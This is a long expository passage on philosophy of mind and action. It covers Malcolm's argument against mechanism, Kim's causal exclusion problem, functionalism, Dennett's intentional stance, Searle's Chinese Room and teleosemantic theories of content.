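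Malcolm concluded that neural laws could not be more basic than the principles of purposive explanation. A more basic law lets us work out when a less basic one would fail. For example, going without food makes people hungry only by way of a chemical condition of their tissues, so we can use a law about that condition to work out when going without food would not make people hungry. But Malcolm held that the principles of purposive explanation are true by virtue of meaning, so they have no exceptions for a neural law to explain.

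This is correct, but it is less of an obstacle to physiology than Malcolm supposed. A widow has, by definition, lost a spouse, and no biological law makes this true. Biology can still explain why a particular woman is a widow. Similarly, neurons might explain why this man wants his hat, even if no fact about neurons makes it true that people who want things tend to pursue them.

Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument* extends the argument to machines. Every movement of a machine has an explanation like the neural explanation of climbing a ladder, so if such explanations exclude purposes, no machine ever acts autonomously. We could then conclude that this is true of torpedoes and thermostats without examining how they work.

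Malcolm expected opponents to attack the second step. They could argue that the man's intention is the neural state that moves his legs, so he would not have moved without it. Malcolm replied that he could not make sense of discovering that an intention is located in someone's brain. Epiphenomenalists hold that a neural state produces both the intention and the movement, while the intention causes nothing. Malcolm objected that the link between intending and doing would then be a coincidence of wiring, and people might always do exactly what they intended not to do, which he considered absurd.

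Malcolm's most striking claim is that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, and Malcolm thought people could not do anything intentionally if they never did anything for a purpose. Even a man who paints a wall for no reason dips the brush in order to paint. So if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, and anyone who asserts it is a counterexample to it. Nor could anyone have rational grounds for asserting it. Malcolm compared this with saying "I am unconscious". I can't truly say that of myself, but a doctor can say it of me, whereas nobody can assert that mechanism is true.

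Malcolm did not claim that this made the doctrine false. He allowed that there might have been a world populated only by organisms whose movements neurophysiology explained completely. His paradox depends entirely on the argument before it. If an utterance can be intentional and also have sufficient neural causes, asserting the doctrine involves no contradiction. Malcolm knew this was the weak point, and wrote in a postscript that he was "not entirely convinced" by his own position and hoped to provoke a good defence of the opposite view.

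One of Malcolm's examples may explain why the position attracted him. A boy runs after a ball, and a technician predicts every movement of his limbs from the state of his nervous system, without considering where the ball is. Malcolm then imagines that the technician controls the boy's limbs. Under that control, moving the ball would make no difference to where the boy runs. But if the technician is only predicting, moving the ball changes the light that reaches the boy's eyes, which changes his neural states and then his path. The technician can leave the ball out of the prediction only because it has already affected the boy's brain.

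### Goldman and Davidson

Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm almost immediately. He accepted that a cause must be necessary for its effect, setting aside effects that have more than one sufficient cause, but he denied that Malcolm's second step follows from the first. Let N be the man's neural state, D his desire for the hat and B his climbing. If N is sufficient for B, then B happens whenever N does, but it doesn't follow that B would have happened without D. If the laws of nature tie D and N together, so that neither occurs without the other, then without D there would have been no N, and without N there would have been no B unless some other neural state had taken its place. So the desire can be necessary for the climbing even though the neural state is sufficient for it.

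This refutes the second step of Malcolm's argument, but it doesn't yet show that desires cause anything. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. In some sense there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but barometers don't cause storms. Goldman's opponent can say that a desire likewise accompanies an action without causing it.

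Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. His argument starts from the difference between having a reason and acting for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates this with a student who asks a question in class and wants both to impress the teacher and to know the answer. If she asked only because she wanted to know, she had both reasons but acted on only one. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only that reason caused her to ask, and it is difficult to say what else the difference could be.

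Davidson later held that each mental event is also a physical event, so a reason is a cause under another description. If the slam of a door wakes a baby, and the slam is the last sound before midnight, then the last sound before midnight woke the baby. Both descriptions refer to one event, so there aren't two competing causes. If the onset of the man's desire is likewise an event in his brain, we can't remove the desire and leave the cause of his climbing in place. Unlike Goldman, Davidson needed no laws linking kinds of desire to kinds of neural state, and he denied that there were any strict laws of that sort.

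The example also shows that an event's effects may depend on only some of its properties. The slam woke the baby because it was loud, not because it was the last sound before midnight. So a critic can grant that the man's desire is a neural event and still doubt that it moved his legs because it was a desire for a hat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a shift in the debate towards this question. Philosophers who no longer believe in immaterial minds still have to explain how mental properties can affect what the body does.

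### Kim's exclusion argument

In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*, Kim (1989) thought that Goldman had left an "inherently unstable" situation. If the desire and the neural state are each sufficient for the climbing, it seems to have one sufficient cause too many, like the death of a man hit by two bullets at once. Goldman can answer that the desire and the neural state are not independent, since a law connects them. But the more he stresses that connection, the less reason there is to count two separate explanations. Kim also asked how we know that the two are not parts of a single cause. He found it incredible that a desire could act on the muscles directly, as if by telekinesis, and thought that it must work through the neurons if it moves the arm at all.

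Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion is that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Malcolm had inferred that a physiological explanation of behaviour rules out an explanation by purposes. Kim held instead that the same behaviour can have both, but that at least one of them must depend on the other or be incomplete. Most of Malcolm's critics could accept this modest conclusion.

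In later work he used a stronger principle about causes to argue against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones even though everything depends on the physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as four claims that are each plausible but seem impossible to hold together. The main positions differ over which claim to give up.

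| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Some events have mental causes. | Epiphenomenalists |
| Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. | Dualists who think that a separate mind acts on the body |
| Mental causes of behaviour are distinct from physical causes. | Reductionists |
| No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in genuine overdetermination. | Compatibilists |

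Rejecting the first claim means accepting that nobody ever eats a peach because they want one. Rejecting the second is hard to reconcile with the conservation of energy and what neuroscientists have learned about movement. Kim's argument therefore gives physicalists a reason to accept the reductionist answer. The argument's conclusion, as stated in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (Mendola, 2022), is that mental properties have effects only if they are identical to physical ones.

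The usual objection to reduction is that one mental property can have many physical bases. A shark and a human can both be hungry for fish, although their brains differ. In a simpler case, one thermostat registers cold by a bent strip and another by a voltage, so registering cold is not the same property as being bent. If Kim is right, it seems that registering cold never turns on a heater, and only bending or voltage does. Some philosophers take this as a sign that Kim's argument excludes too much, since it might also rule out biological and geological causes.

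Compatibilists reject the fourth claim or limit it. Árnadóttir and Crane, in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, discuss a reading on which it only rules out an effect having two sufficient causes. A man's desire for a hat is not sufficient for him to climb, because he also needs working legs and a ladder, so on this reading the desire can be a cause alongside a sufficient neural cause. Kim sometimes stated a stronger version, on which a sufficient cause rules out any other cause. But the firing of one group of neurons can cause a movement even though the state of the whole brain is sufficient for it. Kim can reply that the group is part of the whole brain and not a competing cause. Compatibilists want to say something similar about a desire that exists because the brain is in a certain state.

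Stephen Yablo gave an example in 1992 that supports them. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so it is more informative to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Redness does not compete with scarlet, since being scarlet is one way of being red. If wanting the hat stands to the man's neural state as red stands to scarlet, the desire explains his climbing better than a full list of nerve firings would. Philosophers still dispute whether the desire and the neural state are related in that way.

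Some philosophers want more independence for purposes than this. *Mechanism and purpose*, a defence of natural teleology, holds that mechanistic and teleological explanations are each complete and that neither depends on the other. A mechanistic explanation describes a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, while a teleological one describes a stable relation between a goal and the means to it. Describing only the mechanism does leave something out, because the cat takes a different route round each new fence and only the goal connects the routes. But the cat's brain explains why it can find a new route, so Kim's earlier and weaker claim that one explanation depends on the other is hard to reject.

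### What sets off the heater and what connected it

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, tried to avoid the competition between mechanical and purposive explanations by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that comes before an effect and regularly brings it about, and a structuring cause is whatever made that trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the reason that moving the mouse moves the cursor.

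Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes the thermostat in his own house. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the heater comes on. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The actions of the person who installed the thermostat explain that, and they are the structuring cause. A complete physical account of why the heater came on at 6.15 this morning can therefore leave unexplained why the thermostat controls the heater.

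Dretske thought that we answer questions of the second sort by citing beliefs and desires. He took behaviour to be a process in which an internal state causes a movement, and held that reasons explain why that state came to cause that movement. Suppose a rat has learned to press a bar when a light comes on. The light sets off activity in its brain, which moves its paw. That activity came to control the paw because it indicated the light, and pressing the bar while the light was on brought food. The rat presses now because pressing led to food in the past, which locates Wright's "because" in the animal's history.

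Ludwig argues that this cannot be how reasons explain actions. If we became convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his reasons, even though he would have no history of learning. The same belief can also lead to different behaviour, depending on a person's temper and other desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, so there is no single movement that the belief came to produce.

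Ludwig's deepest objection is that, on Dretske's account, what an internal state represents comes too late to explain how the state gained control of a movement. The state represents something only once it has gained control because of what it indicated, so the earlier indicating explains the control. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that other critics object that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, not what the content of a belief contributes on a particular occasion.

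These are serious objections to Dretske's theory of reasons, but they don't undermine his distinction between causes. Why the heater came on this morning and why the switch controls a heater are different questions, whatever beliefs turn out to be. But the distinction alone doesn't answer Kim. The installer's hand movements as he connected the wires presumably had sufficient physical causes too. If his wanting a warm house could not explain those movements, asking about the day of installation instead of this morning would not help.

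### What compatibility would show

Charles Taylor returned to the problem in a later essay, *How is mechanism conceivable?*, which asks whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanist. If a complete mechanical account can leave room for purposes, that removes an objection to attributing purposes to a mechanism, but it does not show that any particular mechanism has them. The marble in the bowl also has a complete mechanical explanation, and the compatibility of physics with purpose is no reason to think that the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

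In Malcolm's example, we begin by believing that the man wants his hat and ask whether physiology would force us to give up that belief. We have no such belief about the thermostat, since the only person who clearly wanted a warm room was the one who had it installed. We can still explain its behavior in the same form. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* does so by supposing that the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, with both verbs in quotation marks. Whether the verbs could apply literally depends on whether anything in the device has content. Goldman's reply to Malcolm and Yablo's reply to Kim don't address that question, which is easy to overlook in the man's case because we already believe he wants his hat.

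## Meaning from functional organisation

The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room cools, which turns on the heater. Functionalists think that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is that it plays a similar but far more complicated role in its system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the view back to Aristotle and Hobbes, although philosophers fully developed it only in the last third of the twentieth century.

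### A machine with two states

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, an essay first published in 1980, explains the view with a drinks machine. A Coke costs ten cents, and the machine takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has to treat a second nickel differently from the first, so it needs two internal states, S1 and S2. MIT's *Problems of Philosophy*, a set of notes for an introductory course, gives the full table for such a machine:

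| Present state | Coin | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | nickel | nothing | S2 |
| S1 | dime | Coke | S1 |
| S2 | nickel | Coke | S1 |
| S2 | dime | Coke and a nickel | S1 |

Suppose a customer puts in a nickel and then a dime. The machine starts in S1, so the nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into S2. The dime then produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and the machine returns to S1.

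The table defines S1 and S2 only by their roles. A state counts as S2 because a nickel leads to it from S1, a further nickel then produces a Coke, and so on through the rows that mention it. S2 might therefore be a lowered lever in one machine and a charge on a capacitor in another. Block adds that a machine's parts could be all over the world, communicating by radio.

This looks circular, since the definitions of S1 and S2 mention each other. Functionalists avoid the circle by replacing the names with variables, a device named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. There are two states, x and y, such that a nickel received in x produces nothing and leads to y, a nickel received in y produces a Coke and leads back to x, and likewise for the dimes. The machine is in S2 when it is in whatever state takes the place of y. This definition names only coins and Cokes.

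Block applies the same method to pain, using a deliberately silly theory on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. With ∃ meaning "there is", the definition is:

A person has pain if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ [(pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes a wrinkled brow) and the person has x₁].

A serious version would replace this little theory with everything psychology or common sense tells us about pain. Block remarks that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that a person also has a table, though a vastly larger one, and that the person's mental states are states in it.

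Behaviourists had also tried to define mental states by stimuli and responses. They might have said that wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when offered. But a man who wants an ice cream won't take it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he wants even more to lose weight. The definition therefore has to mention his beliefs and other desires, and functionalists include them explicitly. Functionalists also treat mental states as real causes. The behaviourist Gilbert Ryle had denied this. He compared a mental disposition to the brittleness of glass, which he thought was merely the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking.

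Functionalists disagree about whether pain is a functional role or the state that plays it. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor identify pain with the role, so on their view a dog and a person in pain share a state even if their brains have little in common. David Lewis and David Armstrong identify pain with the state that plays the role, which may be one kind of brain state in dogs and another in people. Block compares this with asking whether a carburettor is a certain job in an engine or the piece of metal that does it. The disagreement matters for Kim's exclusion argument because it is easier to see how a piece of metal could cause something than how a job could.

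The usual objection to functionalism is that a state could play the role of pain without feeling like anything. A system of water pipes with the right organisation would have a state that is caused by tissue damage and leads to avoidance, but many people find it hard to believe that the pipes would feel pain. Whether pipes could have beliefs is less clear, because it is less obvious that believing something has to feel like anything.

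### From role to content

Unlike a pain, a belief must be about something. Functional-role semantics is the theory that a state's role gives it its content. Wilfrid Sellars and later Gilbert Harman developed such theories of meaning, which Block counts among the sources of functionalism.

Seeing drops on the window or hearing them drum on the roof tends to cause the belief that it is raining. Someone who has this belief and remembers hanging out the washing will conclude that the washing is getting wet. If she also wants to stay dry, the belief will make her take an umbrella. On this theory, a state with that whole role is a belief that it is raining, and a state with a different role has a different content. A belief that it is snowing might also make her take an umbrella, but it would also lead her to expect white roofs.

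The theory works best for logical words. Suppose a speaker accepts "it is raining and it is cold" whenever they accept both "it is raining" and "it is cold", and accepts each of those whenever they accept the longer sentence. It is hard to see what else they would have to do to mean *and* by "and".

The content of a belief about rain is harder to explain. A farmer who knows that rain spoils cut hay draws conclusions from "it is raining" that a child does not. If every such inference contributes to the content, the farmer and the child never believe the same thing about the weather, and the content of the farmer's belief changed when he learned that rain spoils hay. If only some inferences contribute, the theory needs a way to pick them out, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

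A role can also fit more than one content. The MIT lecture notes say it is tempting to call S1 a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel. Another set of lecture notes, *Common-Sense Functionalism*, describes a machine of the same design that takes larger coins, and says it is "all square" in S1 and fifty cents ahead in S2. That sounds more like a record of what the customer has paid than a desire, but the table fits both descriptions equally well.

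It doesn't even require the states to concern money. In *What is functionalism*, a later piece with almost the same title, Block uses the example of a device that reads a string of digits and has one state for an even number of 1s so far and another for an odd number. If customers used only nickels, the drinks machine would alternate between its two states in exactly the same way. Without the labels "nickel" and "1", nobody could tell from the pattern of states which device was which.

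A functional-role theorist can answer that the labels belong in the theory. Harman, for example, counted a state's causes and effects in the outside world as part of its role. On a view like his, S2 has something to do with nickels because nickels bring it about, and the belief about rain has something to do with rain for the same reason. (Dennett later asked what such a machine's states would be about in a country where a foreign coin worked it equally well.)

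### The intentional stance

Dennett thought we could say what it is to have beliefs without first identifying beliefs with inner states. In *True Believers* (1981) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of how the thing is built. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it should, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she expects it to take an undefended queen.

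For Dennett, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety. He denied that this makes beliefs exist only in the mind of the predictor. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would foresee every movement of a woman's fingers and lips as she ordered shares by telephone. But unless they also took the intentional stance, they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, so they would miss a real regularity.

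*Real Patterns* (1991) proposed that such a regularity is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Imagine a frame of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots in the wrong colour. Listing the colour of each dot takes 900 bits, one for each choice between black and white. But ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so describing the stripes and listing the nine errors takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. By this test the stripes are real, even though they are imperfect and even if nobody has noticed them. Dennett held that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. A neighbour who knows that a man wants his hat back can predict that he will fetch the ladder, go up to the roof and come down again, without knowing anything about his nerves.

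Two observers can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and both descriptions can be equally short. Dennett accepted that there might then be no further fact about which pattern was right, a consequence that many philosophers dislike. For example, two biographers might attribute different beliefs to the same politician and predict his conduct equally well, without either being wrong.

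An example Dennett took from chess programming shows how his view differs from functionalism about inner states. Someone said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. Knowing this was useful when playing against the program, although none of its instructions mentioned this policy and the tendency came from many parts working together. Dennett was content to say that the program had the belief. A functionalist who thinks that each belief is a distinct state, with its own causes and effects, would have to find that state in the program or deny that it had the belief.

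The views also differ on a machine that Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and it answers by looking up the reply. Treating it as an intelligent speaker would predict its answers well, but nothing inside it leads from one thought to another. Dennett usually responds to such cases by saying that nobody could build a list that long, which is true but leaves open whether the machine would have beliefs if somebody did.

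Under the intentional stance, we can treat a thermostat as wanting a warmer room and believing that closing the switch will provide one, and so correctly predict that it will close the switch. If a lamp next to the sensor keeps the switch open while the room grows cold, we can say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm. But the rule "the switch closes below twenty degrees" gives the same predictions in fewer words, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat doesn't make prediction any simpler. The thermostat would also never notice if its switch came to control an air conditioner, whereas a rational agent soon would.

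Dennett acknowledged that the thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices, so its connection with the world is too slight for its states to be about heat in particular. He then imagined giving it an eye that recognises shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. Each addition would leave fewer other devices it could sensibly control, because a mechanism that responds to shivering and to complaints about the cold would be no use for driving a train. Dennett did not think that real belief suddenly begins at any point between the thermostat and a person.

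### The Chinese Room

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought that any theory with this consequence must be false. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he couldn't see how "the hunk of metal on the wall" could have such states. He also thought that if beliefs are everywhere, a theory of belief cannot explain what distinguishes minds from livers and telephones. Dennett could reply that a difference of degree can still be enormous. Searle admitted that he had not argued for his point about thermostats, and his argument concerned a much more capable system.

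He was arguing against a claim he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether the man ate the hamburger, but a reader knows that he didn't, and the program could give the same kind of answer.

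Searle asks us to imagine that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him two batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape. Then they give him a third batch, with more rules for choosing which characters to send back. They call the three batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules a program and what he sends back his answers. After enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't know that he is answering questions.

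Searle did not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. If running a suitable program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran one would understand Chinese.
2. The room, with the man in it, runs such a program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. If the man does not understand Chinese, the room as a whole does not understand it either.
5. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
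6. What is true of this program is true of every other program, whatever the computer is connected to.
7. So no computer understands anything solely because of the program it runs.

He later compressed the argument into three propositions, which Dennett (1987) quotes in *Fast Thinking*. The first is that programs are purely formal, or syntactic. The second is that syntax is not enough for semantics, that is, rules about the shapes of symbols don't give the symbols a meaning. The third is that minds have contents. He concluded that having a program is not enough for having a mind. In this version, the room illustrates the second proposition.

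The belief that it is raining illustrates Searle's point. It has no particular shape, since an English speaker and a Japanese speaker can both hold it while using very different sentences. The conditions that would make it true are what make it that belief, and Searle thought that no rule about shapes would ever mention those conditions.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Defenders of the reply reject premise 4. They accept that the man understands no Chinese, just as someone who thinks that brains understand can accept that no single neuron does.

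Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This doesn't follow as easily as Searle suggests. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, and everything in it is also in him, but he doesn't weigh 300 grams. Something inside him can have a property that he lacks, so Searle needs a further argument to show that understanding is not such a property. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met.

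Searle has two replies to this sort of view. First, our only reason to believe that Jekyll understands is that the Chinese answers are good, and whether good answers are sufficient is what is in dispute. Second, if processing inputs by a program were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand something too, because it can also be described as processing information. (Searle later went further and argued that even being a computer is observer-relative.) A defender can reply that no stomach answers questions about restaurants, and that not every way of processing information is organised like a mind. That is reasonable, but someone then has to say which organisation is the right one.

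Searle's other answer is more telling. The part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the part that handles Chinese has only a rule that one squiggle follows another. That part can still produce a perfect definition of the Chinese word for hamburger when asked in Chinese. The man can pick out the hamburger on the next table in a restaurant, but nothing in the Chinese rules helps him do that.

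A functional-role theorist has good reason to agree with Searle about premise 3. If the man saw a Chinese notice telling everyone to leave the building because of a fire, he would stay where he was, because the characters do not have the role in him that they have in someone who can read them. So the theory that meaning comes from role does not imply that he understands Chinese, and the disagreement is about whether something else in the room has states with the right role.

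Dennett raises a different point, about speed. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and he would call only the fast one a mind. So he can accept step 5 as worded, because running the program is not enough unless it runs quickly. But he holds that a suitably programmed computer does have a mind if it is fast enough to control a body. Searle denies this, and his objection would be the same at any speed. In 1987 Dennett was prepared to bet that only an organic brain could be quick enough to behave like a person, and he thought this bet compatible with strong AI.

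### The robot reply

The robot reply addresses the missing connection between the Chinese word and the hamburger. If the computer were inside a robot that had a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs, and that could walk about, hammer nails and eat, its symbols would stand in causal relations to the things around it. Someone who gives this reply can accept step 5, that the program in the room is not enough. They reject premise 6 because they think a computer with the right connections would understand, even though one without them does not.

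Searle observes that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the claim that understanding is only symbol manipulation. He then imagines the man inside the robot. The man now receives more Chinese characters, some of them from the robot's camera, and some of the characters he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know either of these things. He is still only matching shapes, so Searle concludes that the robot has no mental states.

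The man's ignorance is weaker evidence against the robot reply than Searle needs. Supporters of that reply think that a symbol is about hamburgers because of its connections to hamburgers, and that nobody inside the robot has to know of them. When a person recognises a hamburger, no nerve cell knows what the light in the eye came from. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore works only if he has already defeated the systems reply. However, connecting the camera does not obviously produce meaning either, since the drinks machine is connected to real nickels and few people think that it understands money.

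Searle held that machines can think, though many readers take him to have argued the opposite. "We are precisely such machines," he writes. He thought that an artificial machine with neurons like ours could think too, and that a quite different chemistry might also work, which he considered an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can occur without chlorophyll. He also allowed that a digital computer can think, in the sense that brains can think and can be described as running programs. He denied only that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. In his view, therefore, a mechanism whose parts and causes fully explain what it does could have meanings of its own, provided it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

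Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

Dennett thinks the causal powers Searle has in mind are mysterious. Searle concedes that a device made of silicon chips might match a brain's behaviour perfectly and still have no mind. Dennett asks how anyone could then find out whether it had one, or even whether left-handed people have minds. He suspects that Searle's real subject is consciousness, not meaning, because Searle's case depends on how things seem to the man in the room. This suspicion has some merit, but anyone can see that the man who ignores the fire notice does not understand it.

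### What a role is about

A complete account of a system's states and their causal roles could leave open what those states are about, even if, as the functionalist claims, it would explain everything the system does. Putnam made the point in 1975 with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, a thirsty person on Earth and a thirsty person on Twin Earth could have had states with exactly the same inner roles, and both would have gone to the river with a cup. But the person on Earth would have wanted water, while the person on Twin Earth would have wanted the other liquid. If Putnam is right, the inner roles of their states explain why they went to the river but don't determine what either of them was thinking about.

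Philosophers who accept the example usually conclude, as Harman did, that links to the world must be part of the account. Searle would say that this only adds more causes, and that causes do not amount to meaning. Dennett would say that once we find the interpretation that best predicts the system in its surroundings, there is nothing further to discover. In *Fast Thinking* he uses "derived intentionality" for the meaning that a running program can have, and claims that there is no other kind of intentionality.

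Even someone who sides with Harman has to say which links matter. A woman may believe that it is raining because rain hits her window, or because a neighbour's garden hose sprays it. If her belief were about whatever tends to cause it, it would be the belief that there is either rain or a hose outside. She would then be right when the hose fooled her, and it would be hard to see how she could ever be wrong. To say that she has made a mistake, we need a reason why her belief is supposed to respond to rain and not to the hose.

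## Meaning from a history of selection

The rain and garden hose example illustrates what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state is about whatever causes it, each apparent mistake only adds another alternative to its content ("rain or garden hose"), so the state can never be mistaken.

A stricter kind of correlation doesn't explain how a state can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Dretske defined indication so that a state indicates rain only if, given the state and the background conditions, it is certain to be raining. Nothing can indicate rain falsely under this definition, because a state that occurs when there is only a hose doesn't indicate rain.

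In the 1980s several philosophers, including Dretske, proposed the central idea of teleosemantics, that content depends on what a state is supposed to do. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and it can fail. If the woman's belief is supposed to occur when it is raining, it fails when the hose fools her, and that failure is her mistake. The theory needs a kind of function that a thing can have without performing it. The function can't come from anyone's intentions, since that would only explain the aboutness of one state by the aboutness of another.

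### What a heart is for

Larry Wright's analysis of function, from 1973, has much the same form as his account of acting for the sake of a goal. The function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z results from X's being there.

Manufacturers fit windscreen wipers because the wipers clear rain. Animals have hearts today partly because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, but not because hearts thump. As Garson explains in *Function and Teleology*, this formula doesn't require a cause in the future, since the pumping of earlier hearts helped bring later hearts into existence. The formula also separates functions from lucky benefits, such as noses holding up spectacles, which is not why anybody has a nose.

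Christopher Boorse argued in 1976 that the formula is too broad. Suppose a hose in a laboratory leaks a noxious chemical, and every scientist who tries to mend it passes out, so the leak persists. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out results from its being there, yet it would be odd to say that the leak is for knocking out scientists. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, gives a variant without people. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would carry the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one.

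Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by restricting functions to things with a history of selection. On Neander's 1991 definition, a part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Philosophers call these functions selected effects. The leak and the rock have no such functions, because neither descends from earlier leaks or rocks that were selected for what they did. Boorse had considered this restriction and rejected it.

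A part can keep a selected-effect function that it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because of what earlier pineal glands did. In functionalism, by contrast, a thing usually loses its causal role when it loses the disposition to perform it. Godfrey-Smith thinks a part can still count as defective on a role-based account if it can't do what other parts of its type do. But if a disease damaged every pineal gland in the world, that comparison would no longer reveal a defect, while on the historical account all the glands would be malfunctioning.

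To say that a heart is "supposed to" pump blood is here to describe how hearts came to exist, and it does not follow that anyone ought to do anything.

Adding selection to Wright's formula raises problems. The first windscreen wiper had a function, though it had no ancestors. William Harvey discovered what the heart does in 1628, long before anyone had the theory of natural selection, so he can't have meant that selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan replies that she is giving a theory of what functions are, not reporting what people had in mind, just as chemists gave a theory of what water is when they discovered that it is H₂O.

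Organs that have lost their use pose another problem. Blind cave fish have cysts where their ancestors had eyes. Selection once favoured those eyes for seeing, but biologists don't regard the cysts as malfunctioning eyes. Godfrey-Smith and others therefore count only recent selection. Other philosophers drop history and base a part's function on what it now contributes to keeping the organism alive. One reason is that, on the historical account, an exact copy of a person formed by chance would have no functions and so no thoughts.

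### The eagle call

In her theory, published in 1984, Millikan treats a representation as something that passes between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. Her favourite examples are beavers and bees, but Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies her terms to the vervet monkeys of Kenya. Vervets have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call.

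To find out what the eagle call means, we can proceed as follows:

1. Identify the producer and the consumer. Here they are the monkey that calls and the monkeys that hear it.
2. Find the response. The listeners look up.
3. Find the past occasions on which this response helped the listeners' ancestors to survive, and so helped the response to spread.
4. Ask what condition explains why looking up helped on those occasions. The answer is that there was an eagle overhead.
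5. That condition is the content. The call is true if there is an eagle and false if there isn't.

Suppose a monkey gives an eagle call at a fast-moving cloud. The call is false, even if clouds have caused more eagle calls than eagles have. Looking up at a cloud only wasted effort, so those occasions don't help explain why monkeys now respond as they do. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions under which a consumer's response did what selection favoured it for, and these conditions can be very rare.

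True alarms might be very rare. Suppose that looking up reduces a monkey's fitness by one unit and always saves it if there is an eagle, while failing to notice an eagle reduces its fitness by 500 units. Then looking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is greater than one in 500. Selection could favour monkeys that call at almost any dark shape in the sky, even if more than 99 per cent of their calls were false. Papineau compares such calls to sperm, which have the function of fertilising eggs although nearly all die without doing so.

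An alarm call also carries information about where and when. A call by the river at noon means that there is an eagle by the river at noon, and by the same rule, a later call somewhere else means that there is an eagle at that place and time. The rule for honeybees is more complicated. A bee that has found nectar dances, and the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. Even a dance that no bee has performed before has a definite meaning, because selection favoured the whole system of dances.

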